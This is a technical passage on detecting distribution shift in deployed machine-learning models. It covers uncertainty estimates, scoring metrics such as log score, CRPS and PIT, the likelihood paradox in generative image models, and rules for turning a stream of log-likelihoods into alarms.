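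The widening depends on the prior, though, and the prior may be badly wrong about the new region. At x = 6 in the running example, the true average outcome is 16.8. The straight line predicts 6.3 and misses by 10.5, while a Gaussian process that has returned to a mean of 0 misses by 16.8. With a predictive variance of 1.25, the Gaussian process still gets the higher score, −114 against −129. A score can therefore fall less even when the error is larger, though both scores here are very poor.

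Predictions are not always worse for inputs far from the training data. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes. It does well on extreme inputs because they are easier to classify, whereas a classifier trained only on extreme inputs does badly near the boundary. They also simulated a regression in which the noise grows with x, training on inputs between 0 and 0.5 and testing on inputs between 0 and 1. Of two methods that add a Gaussian process to a neural network, one understated the uncertainty at large x and the other greatly overstated it. Of the four methods they compared, only their own, which adjusts the prior to the new inputs, recovered the pattern of the noise.

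### Redshifts and outcomes with zero density

A galaxy's redshift measures how far the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. Astronomers can estimate it from brightness in a few colour bands, but galaxies of different types at different redshifts can look alike, so a distribution over possible redshifts is more useful than a single estimate. In *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling*, Paulin, Jung and Benczúr (2026) model the logarithm of that distribution with a Gaussian process and then normalize it. They compared this logistic Gaussian process with TabPFN-3.5, a tabular foundation model like TabICL.

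One benchmark, TEDDY, has a training sample A, a sample B from the same distribution and a sample D from a very different one. In D, 95% of galaxies have a magnitude or colour outside the central 99.8% of the training values, compared with 1–2% in B.

| Model trained on TEDDY A | NLL on B | NLL on D |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic Gaussian process | −2.33 | −0.33 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | −2.34 | −1.66 |

Lower scores are better. They are negative here because redshifts occupy a narrow range, which pushes densities above 1. The two models score almost the same on familiar galaxies. On sample D, the logistic Gaussian process's score worsens by 2.00 nats per galaxy, so the typical density it gives to the true redshift falls by a factor of about 7. TabPFN-3.5's score worsens by 0.68 nats, a factor of about 2. Some of the decline in both models may occur because redshifts in D are harder to predict, which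 would worsen even a correct model's score.

The D column leaves out 35 of the 75,924 galaxies. The logistic Gaussian process spreads its probability between zero and a little above the largest redshift in the training data, and those 35 galaxies lie beyond that range, so their predicted density is exactly zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such galaxy is enough to make the average NLL of the whole sample infinite. When Paulin and colleagues replaced the zeros with a small positive density, each of these galaxies added about 23–25 nats to the total NLL, and the average changed only from −0.33 to −0.32. The same predictions can thus have an NLL of −0.32 or infinity, depending on how the scoring code handles zeros. Leaving out the 35 galaxies favours the logistic Gaussian process, as Paulin and colleagues acknowledge, but it still scores much worse.

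A monitor should probably count zero-density outcomes separately and put a floor under the density before averaging. If the inputs are likely to move, a model that can only predict outcomes within the training range is still a poor choice, because new inputs tend to bring new outcomes.

The return to the prior described above probably explains the poor result. The model represents each galaxy by its similarity to 1,000 anchor points among the training inputs. When a galaxy is far from all of them, the similarities and the Gaussian process both approach zero, and the predicted distribution barely depends on the galaxy. Paulin and colleagues checked this by measuring the size of the Gaussian process's contribution for each galaxy. The median was within 3% of the training median on familiar test samples, but only half the training median on TEDDY D.

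The check also showed that the shrinkage isn't a reliable guide to how much the score will suffer. On sample D of HAPPY, a second benchmark, the contribution shrank almost as much, yet the model trailed TabPFN-3.5 by only 0.033 nats. One difference is that only 11% of the galaxies in sample D were outside the central training range.

### Ensembles on held-out tails

Ensembles instead widen their predictions when their members disagree. Networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree where the training data constrain them and may disagree elsewhere. If member k predicts mean μₖ(x) and variance σₖ²(x), the ensemble's variance is the average of the σₖ², which represents noise in the outcome, plus the variance of the μₖ, which represents uncertainty about the function.

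Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, tested how these parts respond to a shift in the inputs. BatchEnsemble is an ensemble that needs fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. For each dataset, they picked the two most influential numerical features and put every row in the lowest or highest 2.5% of either feature in the test set instead of the training set. They then added enough ordinary rows to bring the test set to about a fifth of the data. If the two features are independent, tail rows make up roughly half of such a test set, so its averages understate the effect on the tails.

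On California house prices, the change was large. Errors and variances below are on a scale where the data run from 0 to 1.

| Model | RMSE, ordinary test | RMSE, with tails | Average variance, ordinary test | Average variance, with tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | about 0.10 | about 0.54 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | about 0.10 | about 0.54 | 0.024 | 0.226 |
| BatchEnsemble | about 0.10 | about 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.111 |
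| Deep ensemble | about 0.10 | about 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.417 |

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network at prediction time and treats the resulting predictions as an ensemble. The single network's squared error with the tails included is about 0.29, more than six times its predicted variance. That variance can't include uncertainty about the function, because there are no ensemble members whose predictions could differ. The deep ensemble has the opposite problem, since its variance of 0.417 is about 13 times its squared error of 0.03. It nevertheless had the best NLL of the four, closely followed by BatchEnsemble. That fits the formula, which penalizes understating the variance more than overstating it. Overstating the variance thirteenfold everywhere would add 0.82 nats to the NLL, compared with 4.7 for understating it by the same factor.

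On the second regression dataset, which records the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, prediction errors were similar with and without the tails, and no model's average variance changed by more than 0.003. The outcome is noisy, with a noise variance of about 0.025 on the same scale, and the relation may be close enough to a straight line for the networks to extrapolate it safely. The same method of creating a shift therefore harmed none of the models on this dataset but badly damaged some on the other, although an input-density monitor might well raise an alarm on both.

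### Intervals that stop covering

Many users prefer an interval to a density, and tests of intervals give similar results. The earlier evidence comes mostly from images. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) assembled eight image datasets with a numerical outcome, such as the number of cells in a microscope picture or the volume of a heart chamber. They trained networks to produce 90% prediction intervals, then adjusted the intervals until they contained the true outcome for exactly 90% of held-out images from the training distribution.

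Without a shift, coverage on new images stayed close to 90%. In a variant of the cell-counting task where the training images had 50 to 150 cells and the test images had 1 to 200, an ensemble's coverage dropped to about 59%. No standard method reached 90% on any of the six real-world datasets. When the training and test tissue images came from different hospitals, most methods covered only 55–70%. Not all of these were pure covariate shifts. For instance, restricting the range of the outcome also changes its distribution given the input wherever the outcome is noisy.

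Gustafsson and colleagues also used an input density to decide when to withhold predictions. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the network's internal features and rejected images whose density was below that of 95% of the held-out images. On the cell-counting variant, coverage rose from about 54% to 89%, but only 54% of the images received predictions. On the heart data, the filter rejected 29% of the images and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The filter removed unfamiliar images in both cases, but most of those it removed from the heart data were not ones whose intervals missed the true value.

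*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) is a broader test, comparing 12 methods on seven engineering datasets at three grades of shift. The first grade had no shift. In the second, the new inputs were concentrated at one end of the training range. In the third, five of the datasets required extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. In the other two datasets, the relation between input and outcome changed as well, so the overall averages mix the effects of shifted inputs with those of a changed relation.

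The intervals were meant to cover 95% of outcomes. Without a shift, conformal methods, which use held-out errors to set the interval width, covered at least 94.6% on every dataset. At the third grade of shift, the 11 methods that always return an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. The twelfth method, which weights the held-out errors by an estimated density ratio, returned no interval for 85% of the points.

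The methods failed in different ways. Tree-based models predict a constant beyond the last training value, so their intervals stopped widening where they needed to be wider. Ensembles were good at ranking which predictions would be worst but made the intervals too narrow. Gaussian processes sometimes achieved full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the entire range of the outcome. The choice of kernel, made on training data alone, changed their coverage by up to 47 percentage points in either direction. Improvements from tuning on the training distribution were almost uncorrelated with improvements under the hardest shift (0.04). A good score on reference data therefore helps little in choosing a model that will perform well outside its training range.

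The problem is partly similar in classification. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image models, found that a Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. Rescaling the model's confidence by a factor fitted on clean images left the calibration error at 0.40.

### Which predictive metric should a monitor follow?

The log score combines accuracy and stated uncertainty in one number, so a change in the score alone doesn't show which of them changed. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) points to a well-known comparison in which Monte Carlo dropout matched or beat its rivals' log-likelihoods on all ten datasets. It also had smaller errors on nine of them, so the comparison couldn't show whether its uncertainty estimates were any better.

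A model can also have a better log-likelihood but a larger error. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues constructed two examples in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022). In the first, the outcome follows a sine wave with a little noise. One Gaussian process fit the wave well, with an RMSE of 0.355, but its noise variance was fixed at 1.6, which was far too high. Another failed to fit the wave and had an RMSE of 0.737, yet its log-likelihood was substantially higher because its predicted variance suited its errors.

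The second example doesn't depend on a badly chosen variance. The outcome is x plus noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. One model had the correct line but normal noise, and the other had Laplace noise but an intercept fixed at 0.45 instead of the correct value of zero. After maximum-likelihood fitting on 100,000 points, the second model had the better test log-likelihood (−1.389 against −1.420) but the worse RMSE (1.025 against 1.000).

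Those comparisons are between models, whereas a monitor follows one model over time. If the model's predicted variance is constant, its score changes only when the squared error does. If the predicted variance depends on the input, the score can change even when the squared error does not. For example, suppose the true error variance is 0.25 everywhere, but the model predicts a variance of 0.25 for familiar homes and 1 for unfamiliar ones. A shift from familiar to unfamiliar homes lowers its average score from −0.726 to −1.044, although its errors are no larger.

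#### CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares cumulative distributions. If F is the predicted cumulative distribution and y the outcome,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where the indicator 1{z ≥ y} is 1 for z at or above the outcome and 0 below it. Lower is better. The result is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that is a single number it equals the absolute error.

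The main practical difference is that CRPS gives outliers less weight than the log score does. Under the earlier forecast of 300,000 for a home, with a standard deviation of 20,000, a sale at 340,000 lowers the log score by 2 nats through its error term and has a CRPS of about 29,000. A sale at 500,000, perhaps a typing error, lowers the log score by 50 nats through the same term and has a CRPS of about 189,000. The second sale therefore counts 25 times as much as the first in the log score's error term, but only 6.5 times as much in CRPS. In a batch of 50 sales, the second sale alone would lower the average log score by 1 nat.

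On another of their redshift benchmarks, Paulin and colleagues set a minimum on the probabilities from TabPFN-3.5 to deal with rounding. In one run, this changed the score of only one galaxy out of 50,000, but it moved the average by 0.014 nats, more than the average difference of 0.011 between the two leading models on that benchmark.

CRPS is robust, but it is insensitive to the fine shape of the density. On HAPPY's familiar sample, TabPFN-3.5 and the second version of TabICL had nearly identical CRPS values (0.0200 and 0.0201), but TabICL's log score was 0.17 nats worse. CRPS would also have remained finite for the 35 galaxies with zero density. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the user cares about outcomes that the model treats as impossible.

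CRPS depends more on units than the log score does. Converting prices from euros to cents multiplies every CRPS by 100 but doesn't affect changes in the log score. If large homes have larger price errors, a shift towards them raises the average CRPS even when the errors are the same percentage of the price. The log score also falls, by the logarithm of the factor by which the scale increases. Lawal and colleagues divided CRPS by the range of the outcome to compare datasets, and reported NLL only within each dataset.

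#### Coverage and the probability integral transform

Interval coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals, has no units and is easy to understand. A gross outlier counts as one miss, like any other outcome outside its interval. In the running example, coverage of the line's 90% interval falls from 91% to 53% when the inputs shift to N(2,1). This drop would be easy to detect in a batch of 50 homes, where chance alone moves coverage by about 4 percentage points.

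Coverage does not penalize wide intervals. An interval from zero to infinity covers every price, and the Gaussian processes with intervals twice the outcome's range had perfect coverage for nearly the same reason. Lawal and colleagues therefore ranked methods by the Winkler score, which for a 95% interval is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, extends the idea to all intervals at once. For each outcome y, it computes F(y), the predicted probability of a value at or below y. If the predicted distributions are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near both ends means the predicted distributions are too narrow, and too many near one end means they are biased. On N(2,1) the straight line is 1.2 too low on average, so its PIT values cluster towards 1. An average log score would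 not show whether the predictions were too low or too high.

Uniform PIT values don't prove that predictions are useful. A model that ignored floor area and predicted the overall distribution of prices for every home would have uniform PIT values on the training distribution. PIT values can also look uniform when the predicted variances are too large for some inputs and too small for others, because the errors cancel. In the tail-holdout test on California housing, the single network had the best calibration of the four models, although its RMSE was three times that of the ensembles. On HAPPY D, the logistic Gaussian process was slightly better calibrated than TabPFN-3.5 by the PIT but had the worse log score.

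| Metric | Units | Effect of one very large error | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | nats | grows with the square of the error under a normal model; infinite if the density is zero | whether the errors or the stated variance changed |
| CRPS | those of the outcome | grows in proportion to the error | fine shape of the density; outcomes with zero density |
| Interval coverage | none | one miss | width of the intervals; size of the misses |
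| PIT | none | one value near 0 or 1 | vague predictions; faults that cancel across inputs |

A regression monitor can reasonably track the log score, split into its two terms and computed with a floor on the density, along with the coverage of whichever interval people use. If the outcomes contain many data-entry errors, CRPS is a safer main metric.

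## When do unfamiliar inputs receive a higher density than familiar ones?

Unfamiliar inputs can receive a higher density than familiar ones when they vary less than the training data and fall where the model's density is high. This seldom happens to single unusual rows in ordinary tabular data, but it happens often enough with images that researchers call it the likelihood paradox.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) brought the problem to wide attention in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street scenes. Each picture consists of 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The negative log-likelihood averaged 3.464 bits per value on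 the photographs and 2.389 on the house numbers, so the average log-likelihood of a house number was about 2,290 nats higher than that of a photograph. According to Kim and colleagues, *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* later reported an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow's log-likelihood, which means that the house number had the higher density in about 94% of random pairs of one photograph and one house number.

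Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in Glow, a VAE and PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher density to handwritten digits, and models trained on celebrity faces gave higher density to house numbers. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow trained on house numbers gives photographs a lower density. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. It also persists in newer density models. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels also gave higher density to house numbers.

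### Low entropy and typical sets

By the identity given earlier, the average log-density rises after a shift when the drop in entropy exceeds the divergence. The 2018 figures allow a rough check. A Glow model trained on images of house numbers averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on unseen ones, which is roughly their entropy, just as 3.464 is roughly the entropy of the photographs. Both figures are slightly too high because no fitted model is perfect. House numbers therefore have about 1.41 bits less entropy per dimension. Scoring them with the photograph model instead of their own adds only 0.33 bits, a rough estimate of the divergence, so their average log-density under the photograph model is 1.08 bits per dimension higher than that of the photographs.

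*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* tested this explanation by adding random noise to the house numbers, which raises their entropy. The AUROC rose from close to 0 to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01. Entropy does not explain everything, and the divergence must account for the rest. In the pure-noise test described earlier, a flow trained on faces responded much like one trained on house numbers, even though faces have about as much entropy as CIFAR-10 photographs.

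A second explanation starts from where high-dimensional data lie. For a standard normal distribution N(0, I) in d dimensions,

log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ½‖x‖².

With d = 3,072, the last term averages 1,536 nats across draws, with a standard deviation of about 39. It is zero at the origin, so the log-density there is 1,536 nats, or 39 standard deviations, above that of an average draw. Yet draws practically never land near the origin. Their distance from it averages about 55 units, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, because the thin shell at that distance has vastly more volume than the region around the origin. If the 3,072 numbers were standardized pixels, the origin would be a flat picture of average colour.

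The typical set contains the points, or batches of points, whose average log-density is close to the expected value −H(p). The two-sided test described earlier checks membership of this set and would reject the origin. The typical-set and low-entropy explanations are largely compatible. Both describe how density can be highest where samples are rare, but the typical set applies to individual points and low entropy to averages.

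### Neighbouring pixels and estimation error

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2020 that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate and learn little about what a picture shows. Suppose a Gaussian model gives each pixel a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the previous pixel, so that its variance given that pixel is 0.19. In a familiar picture, the squared prediction error averages 0.19, which lowers the log-likelihood by an average of half a nat per pixel. In a flat picture where every pixel equals 1, the prediction is 0.9 and the squared error is 0.01, which lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.03 nats per pixel. Over 3,072 pixels, the flat picture's log-likelihood is more than 1,400 nats higher than the familiar picture's.

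Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, scored damaged CIFAR-10 pictures with a Glow trained on clean ones. The log-likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 for added Gaussian noise but only 0.19 for Gaussian blur and 0.17 for altered contrast, so blurred and contrast-altered pictures usually received a higher density than clean ones. Blurring doesn't change what a picture shows, but it makes the pixels easier to predict from their neighbours.

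Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attributed the higher density of unfamiliar inputs to estimation error, according to Kim and colleagues. This explanation is plausible because a collection of animal and vehicle images contains almost no house numbers, so the true density of house numbers should be close to zero. A perfect model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar inputs only if they fall where the training distribution has appreciable density. This happens in the running example, where the contraction to N(0, 0.25) raises the average log-likelihood under the exact density.

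A small estimation error is enough to give unfamiliar inputs a higher density. Suppose a model of photographs is perfect except that it assigns a total probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ to house numbers, distributed as real house numbers are. This error lowers the log-likelihood of each training picture by about e⁻¹⁰⁰ nats, which is too little to detect with any realistic dataset, and the model would generate a house number about once in 10⁴³ samples. The model gives house numbers a log-likelihood only 100 nats lower than a perfect model of house numbers would. Because their entropy is about 3,000 nats lower than that of the photographs, their average log-likelihood is still about 2,900 nats higher. The error gives house numbers a little probability, which their low entropy concentrates into a high density. Estimation error and low entropy are therefore compatible explanations, and for images both probably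 contribute.

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which has nothing to do with images or with fitting. Density depends on how the analyst records the input. If z = f(x) is an invertible way of rewriting x, the change-of-variables formula used for flows gives

log p(z) = log p(x) − log |f′(x)|.

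The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

Suppose the logarithm of floor area follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the median home has 100 square metres. An analyst can model either the area or its logarithm:

| Home | Log-density, using log area | Log-density, using area |
|---|---|---|
| 45 square metres | −1.501 | −5.308 |
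| 200 square metres | −1.187 | −6.485 |

The small home has the lower density when the model uses log area, but the large home does when it uses area. Both columns are exactly right for the same population of homes. A change of units can't reverse the ranking like this, because it shifts every log-density by the same amount.

Le Lan and Dinh also show that a suitable choice of f makes the density constant. In the running example, replacing x with its percentile in the training distribution gives every home a log-density of 0. The average is then 0 before and after every shift, including the shift to N(2,1), so neither the one-sided nor the two-sided test can detect a shift. Other choices of f can produce any ranking an adversary wants. Tests based on density therefore violate the principle Le Lan and Dinh propose, that with unlimited data, the classification of an input should not depend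 on an invertible change of coordinates.

An engineer may object that nobody records floor areas as percentiles, and that the usual coordinates reflect some knowledge of which differences matter. Le Lan and Dinh would accept that defence if the engineer made the knowledge explicit. The choice of coordinates does not affect a monitor's false-alarm rate, provided that the reference data go through the same transformation, but it does affect which shifts the monitor can detect. In the identity, the divergence KL(q‖p) is the same in all coordinates because the factor |f′(x)| cancels, as it does in the density ratio w(x), but the entropy changes with the coordinates. The low entropy of house numbers therefore depends on the use of pixel brightness as a coordinate as well as on the images themselves.

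### Corrections to the likelihood

Most proposed remedies subtract something from the log-likelihood or change what the model scores. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unusual input.

The likelihood ratio compares the model with a background model, p_b, trained on randomly perturbed pictures:

log p_b(x) − log p(x).

The idea is that both models learn the general statistics of pixels, which then cancel, while only p learns the content. The complexity correction instead uses the length L(x) of the picture after ordinary PNG compression:

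−log p(x) − L(x),

with both terms in bits. An ideal code based on the model would need −log p(x) bits, up to a constant for the precision of the pixels, so the score is high when the model compresses the picture poorly compared with PNG. The typicality test is the earlier two-sided test applied to a single picture.

Entropy manipulation is the most recent of these methods. A pretrained image network measures the cosine similarity λ between the new picture and the most similar training picture. The method then adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to every pixel value and scores

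−log p(x + ε).

Pictures unlike any training picture receive more noise, which raises their entropy and lowers their likelihood. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* set α to 0.4 and compared the methods on ten pairs of datasets, using one type of flow. Four of the pairs show the pattern. The first dataset named in each heading is the training data.

| Score (AUROC) | CIFAR-10, then SVHN | CIFAR-10, then faces | Faces, then CIFAR-10 | Digits, then clothing |
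|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Typicality test | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Entropy manipulation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Similarity λ alone | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three corrections fix the well-known case, but each makes detection worse on at least one other pair. The likelihood ratio does badly on the digits-and-clothing pair, which plain likelihood separated almost perfectly. The typicality test is poor at detecting faces, presumably because their log-densities are closer to the average than those of many CIFAR-10 photographs.

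Entropy manipulation performed well, but the similarity score alone (last row) did as well or better on nine of the ten pairs, so the pretrained network supplies nearly all the detection. A variant that discarded the picture and scored only the added noise worked about as well. The paper acknowledges this and reports a further test that replaced the similarities with random numbers whose AUROC was about 0.76. The likelihood raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82. But the test used flows trained on images of house numbers, and plain likelihood without added noise scored at least 0.995 for these flows on the same pairs. Adding noise according to a poor similarity score therefore removed most of what the likelihood could detect.

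#### Likelihood in a pretrained representation

A more direct use of a pretrained network is to fit the density to its internal features for each picture instead of to the picture itself. Ding and colleagues did this with a diffusion model. They trained it on features of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and took the unfamiliar pictures from four other datasets. With features from one vision transformer, the likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.929 for the next best method that needs no labels. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, which could then score 1,500 sets of features per second.

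The advantage depended heavily on the network that supplied the features. Among the methods that don't use labels, likelihood came first with two of the nine networks tested on ImageNet and last with the other seven. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For recognizing tumours after training on healthy tissue, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.89 with features from a network trained on tissue images and 0.61 with features from one trained on everyday photographs.

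In terms of Le Lan and Dinh's argument, the pretrained network is a choice of coordinates, made by people who knew which differences between pictures matter. Unlike their f, the network isn't invertible, so a shift in whatever it discards can't be detected. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, and a detector that measured distance in its features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated a given unfamiliar dataset from the familiar data raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, and people monitoring a deployed model don't know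 in advance which unfamiliar data it will receive.

### CovariateFlow and damaged images

For an industrial camera or a medical scanner, a likely shift is a fault in the image itself, such as noise, blur or poor contrast. Pretrained features may smooth out such faults. Viviers and colleagues designed CovariateFlow for this problem. It splits each image into a blurred version x_L and the remaining fine detail x_H, then fits a flow to the detail given the blurred version, log p(x_H | x_L). The flow has under a million parameters, compared with 44 million for their Glow model.

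The paper's combined score measures how far a picture's log-likelihood is from the average on clean pictures, and adds the same measure for the size of the log-likelihood's gradient with respect to the input. Both distances are in standard deviations. The paper calls the gradient size "typicality", but it is not the quantity used in the typical-set test above.

The model was trained on clean photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and tested on copies with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity.

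| Damage (average AUROC) | Log-likelihood | Gradient size | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.779 | 0.229 | 0.755 |
| Defocus blur | 0.049 | 0.775 | 0.811 |
| Contrast | 0.003 | 0.844 | 0.914 |
| Snow | 0.264 | 0.591 | 0.518 |
| All 15 kinds | 0.255 | 0.618 | 0.723 |

(One caption in the paper gives 25.8% for the log-likelihood, but the detailed results average 25.5%.)

An AUROC of 0.003 means that the log-likelihood separates the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign would give 0.997. The averages in the bottom row therefore leave out a lot of information, and they depend on the mix of damage. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 test, which includes more kinds of noise, the log-likelihood scores higher than the gradient (0.583 versus 0.455), which reverses their order here.

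Much of the combined score's advantage may come from taking absolute values. Its first term alone is a two-sided likelihood test, which ought to catch both noise and low contrast, but the comparison doesn't include that term by itself. Some of the gain does come from CovariateFlow's design, since on CIFAR-10 it reached 0.749 with the combined score, compared with 0.678 for an ordinary flow fitted to whole pictures. The filter width also appears to have been chosen using the same damaged pictures, which would make the results somewhat optimistic.

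Adding the two distances can also worsen detection. At the second of five levels of Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood scored 0.689, while the combined score was 0.422, which is below chance. Across all types of damage, the combined score had a 60% false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which is far too high for judging single pictures.

### Do ordinary tables have the same problem?

Most regression models take a few dozen columns as input, and for these the evidence is more reassuring. Kim and colleagues trained a simple flow on half the normal rows of each of 47 tables, then tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. Its log-likelihood had a mean AUROC of 0.8575, compared with 0.8363 for the best of 13 competing methods, a neural network called DRL. The flow ranked first or second on 40% of the tables and ninth or lower on 6%.

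They also proposed a definition of the paradox, to separate a failure of likelihood from a table on which nothing works. Likelihood fails on a dataset if

- the share of competing methods with a higher AUROC exceeds β, and
- the smallest lead among those methods exceeds γ.

House numbers easily meet this definition under a model of CIFAR-10, because likelihood scored 0.064 and other methods scored more than 0.90. None of the 47 tables met it with β between 8/13 and 12/13 and γ between 0.3 and 0.6.

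The closest thing to an exception is the yeast table, where the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.4652, meaning that an anomalous row had a higher density than a normal one slightly more often than not. Seven of the 13 other methods did better, but one by only 0.0002, so the table does not count as a failure. Eight of the 13 also scored below 0.5, and the best reached only 0.6315.

The definition is lenient because it uses the smallest lead, so likelihood passes if even one competitor does only slightly better, however well the others do. Using the largest lead would not have changed the verdict, but only because no method beat likelihood by more than 0.17 on any table, and the lowest γ was 0.3. For someone running a monitor, an AUROC below 0.5 is a problem even if every alternative is equally bad. By that standard, likelihood fails only on yeast, though it scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on four other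 tables.

#### Why tables differ from images

Kim and colleagues give two reasons, dimension and correlation. Their theorem on dimension assumes independent inputs and a well-fitted model. If the new data's entropy is lower than the familiar data's by more than the divergence between the two distributions, the lower bound on the familiar data's advantage in average log-likelihood falls in proportion to the number of inputs. In the running example, when floor area contracts from N(0, 1) to N(0, 0.25), the average log-density rises by 0.375 nats, and the AUROC for single homes is 0.30. With ten independent inputs that all contract in this way, the average rises by 3.75 nats and the AUROC drops to 0.02.

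High dimension magnifies whichever density ordering is already there. In a test on images, reducing them to fewer independent components weakened the ordering in both directions. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With the datasets swapped, where likelihood works, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. High dimension does not create the inversion, which remained with 30 components and occurs with a single input in the running example.

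Correlation is harder to compare across columns of different types, so the researchers estimated each dataset's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. Strong correlations make it small compared with the number of columns. For CIFAR-10 the estimate was 11, or 0.4% of its 3,072 dimensions. In the tables they list, the ratio ranges from 39% to 81%. It was below one half for 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow ranked third or lower. This suggests that strong correlation goes with poorer detection, but showing it would require the same share for the other 19 tables.

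A third reason, which seems at least as important for monitoring, is that labelled anomalies, such as fraudulent payments or faulty parts, tend to be more spread out than normal rows. A deployed model can also meet shifts that make its inputs less varied, for example when a lender stops accepting risky applicants or a sensor sticks near its usual reading. The 47 tables provide little evidence about such shifts. A two-sided test on batches protects against them, but using a table with few columns does not.

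### Does density answer the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors don't measure what their users want to know. They focus mainly on classifiers. A classifier can give similar probabilities to "cat" and "dog" for a blurry animal, even though both classes are familiar, and it can give a high probability to "dog" for an aeroplane. They extend the criticism to density models, which they argue have fundamental limitations of their own.

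Choosing between Bishop's two hypotheses requires a ratio of densities, and p(x) is only one term in that ratio. A very large home may have a low density and still belong to the original market, since every market has a few. Fifty average homes in a row have high densities but may be the product of a broken data feed. Deciding either case from log p(x) requires some assumption about the other distribution.

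For a single input, this objection seems to me hard to escape, and choosing a better density model doesn't answer it.

Shift is easier to detect in a batch than in a single input, because the new inputs provide evidence about the other distribution, and comparing their log-densities with those of reference data uses some of that evidence. A regression model's users may also want to know, more narrowly, whether the training data did much to determine the prediction for this particular home. Low density is directly relevant to that question, even when the home comes from the same market as all the others.

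## How is a stream of log-likelihoods turned into an alarm?

An alarm rule states how far a run of log-likelihoods may fall, or rise, before someone has to look. Setting one is harder than it sounds because a monitor tests the data again and again, and every test is another chance of a false alarm. The rules below work with either log-likelihood. The examples use log p(x) and assume independent observations. (Correlated data, which a later section covers, can raise the false-alarm rate considerably.)

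### From one batch to many

In the running example, the mean log-density of 50 unshifted homes has an expected value of −1.419 and a standard error of 0.1. Log-densities have a long lower tail, so about 6% of batch means fall below −1.583, which would be the 5% limit if batch means followed a normal distribution. The correct 5% limit is −1.594. Resampling batches from held-out data, as in the two-sided test described earlier, gives this limit without assuming a shape for the distribution.

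A team that tests one batch a day at the 5% level has a better than even chance of a false alarm within 14 days, and should expect about 18 in a year. It could make each test stricter than the last, for example by giving the kth batch a false-alarm probability of 0.03/k², which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% however long the monitor runs. But by the thousandth batch, the mean log-likelihood has to fall by about 5.4 standard errors to raise an alarm, compared with 1.6 for a single test at the 5% level. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tries corrections of this general kind, testing after every batch of 25 observations and also after every observation.

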